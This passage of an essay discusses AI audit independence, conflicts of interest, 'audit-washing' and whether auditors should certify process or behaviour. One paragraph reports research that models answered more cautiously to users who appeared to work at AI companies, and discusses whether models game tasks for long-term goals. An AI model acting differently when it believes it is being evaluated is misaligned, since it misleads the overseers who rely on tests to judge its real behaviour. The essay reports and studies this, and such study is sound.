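Some terms protect the evaluators. OpenAI may not demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Readers of Apollo's reports should look for such statements first.

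### Money, friendship and audit-washing

A fee that doesn't depend on the audit's result isn't enough to make an auditor independent. Brundage and colleagues observe that the auditor may still hope for future work or continued access. Rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but AI auditors may struggle to stay under that limit because there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to develop payment models in which the audited company does not pay the auditor directly.

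The Digital Services Act bans audit fees that depend on the result, prohibits auditors from selling the platform other services on the same matters for a year before and after the audit, and limits them to ten consecutive years with one platform.

Conflicts of interest can arise even without an audit fee. NPR reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for its first embedded evaluation, although the two also have a business relationship in which Accenture promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it discloses that free use of their products and access to unreleased models encourage it to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies.

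Embedding evaluators could make the problem of personal ties worse. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise their new friends. But he also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless without anyone to explain them. Rotating the auditors seems better than keeping them away from staff.

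More access also gives auditors more material than they can read. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers described the agents' results as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the settings tested. He still thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Transluce found that models behaved somewhat differently for different users, giving more cautious answers to users who appeared to work at AI companies. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who appears to work at an AI company could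 still get unrepresentative results.

An inadequate audit can be worse than none. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for audits that give false assurance that a company complies with norms or laws. One example is the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission requires under settlements with companies, which compare a company with its own goals. Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance, although during the same period courts had ruled against it in several cases, some of which suggested that it had broken wiretapping law.

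Even a critical and independent audit may change little. In 2020, outside auditors commissioned by Facebook published a scathing 89-page report on civil rights at the company. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals but not all, and nothing compelled it to adopt the rest.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked for a similar pattern in AI evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings of significant risk (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Some companies may have fixed problems quietly, so the true share of findings without such a response is probably lower. An auditor can make responses easier to judge by listing each earlier finding in the next report, with what the operator did about it and whether the auditor has checked the repair.

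### Whether to certify behaviour or only process

Because of these difficulties, some people think auditors should give opinions only on process, meaning how an operator builds, tests and releases its systems. Records can show that a company followed its release procedure, and procedures usually change slowly enough for a yearly audit. Nobody can test every attack on a chatbot, and its behaviour may change with the next update. Lam and colleagues' preference for reviewing a company's tests over running new ones is consistent with this view.

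The objection is that a company can follow a bad procedure perfectly. An auditor could confirm that a social network's engineers documented, reviewed and approved the rule about blocked accounts, and the rule would still be just as easy to abuse. Google's privacy assessment shows that this problem occurs in practice. Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

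Much of the disagreement disappears if auditors stop using "certify" for both following a procedure and resisting attack. An auditor with good records can give reasonable assurance that a company followed its procedure. For resistance to attack, the auditor can only report what happened in a described test, as in the sample opinion. Auditing both is useful, and so is rerunning some of the company's own tests, because a result the auditor can't reproduce casts doubt on the process as well as the system. If the client pays only for a process audit, the auditor should state near the top of the opinion that they did not test whether the system withstands attack.
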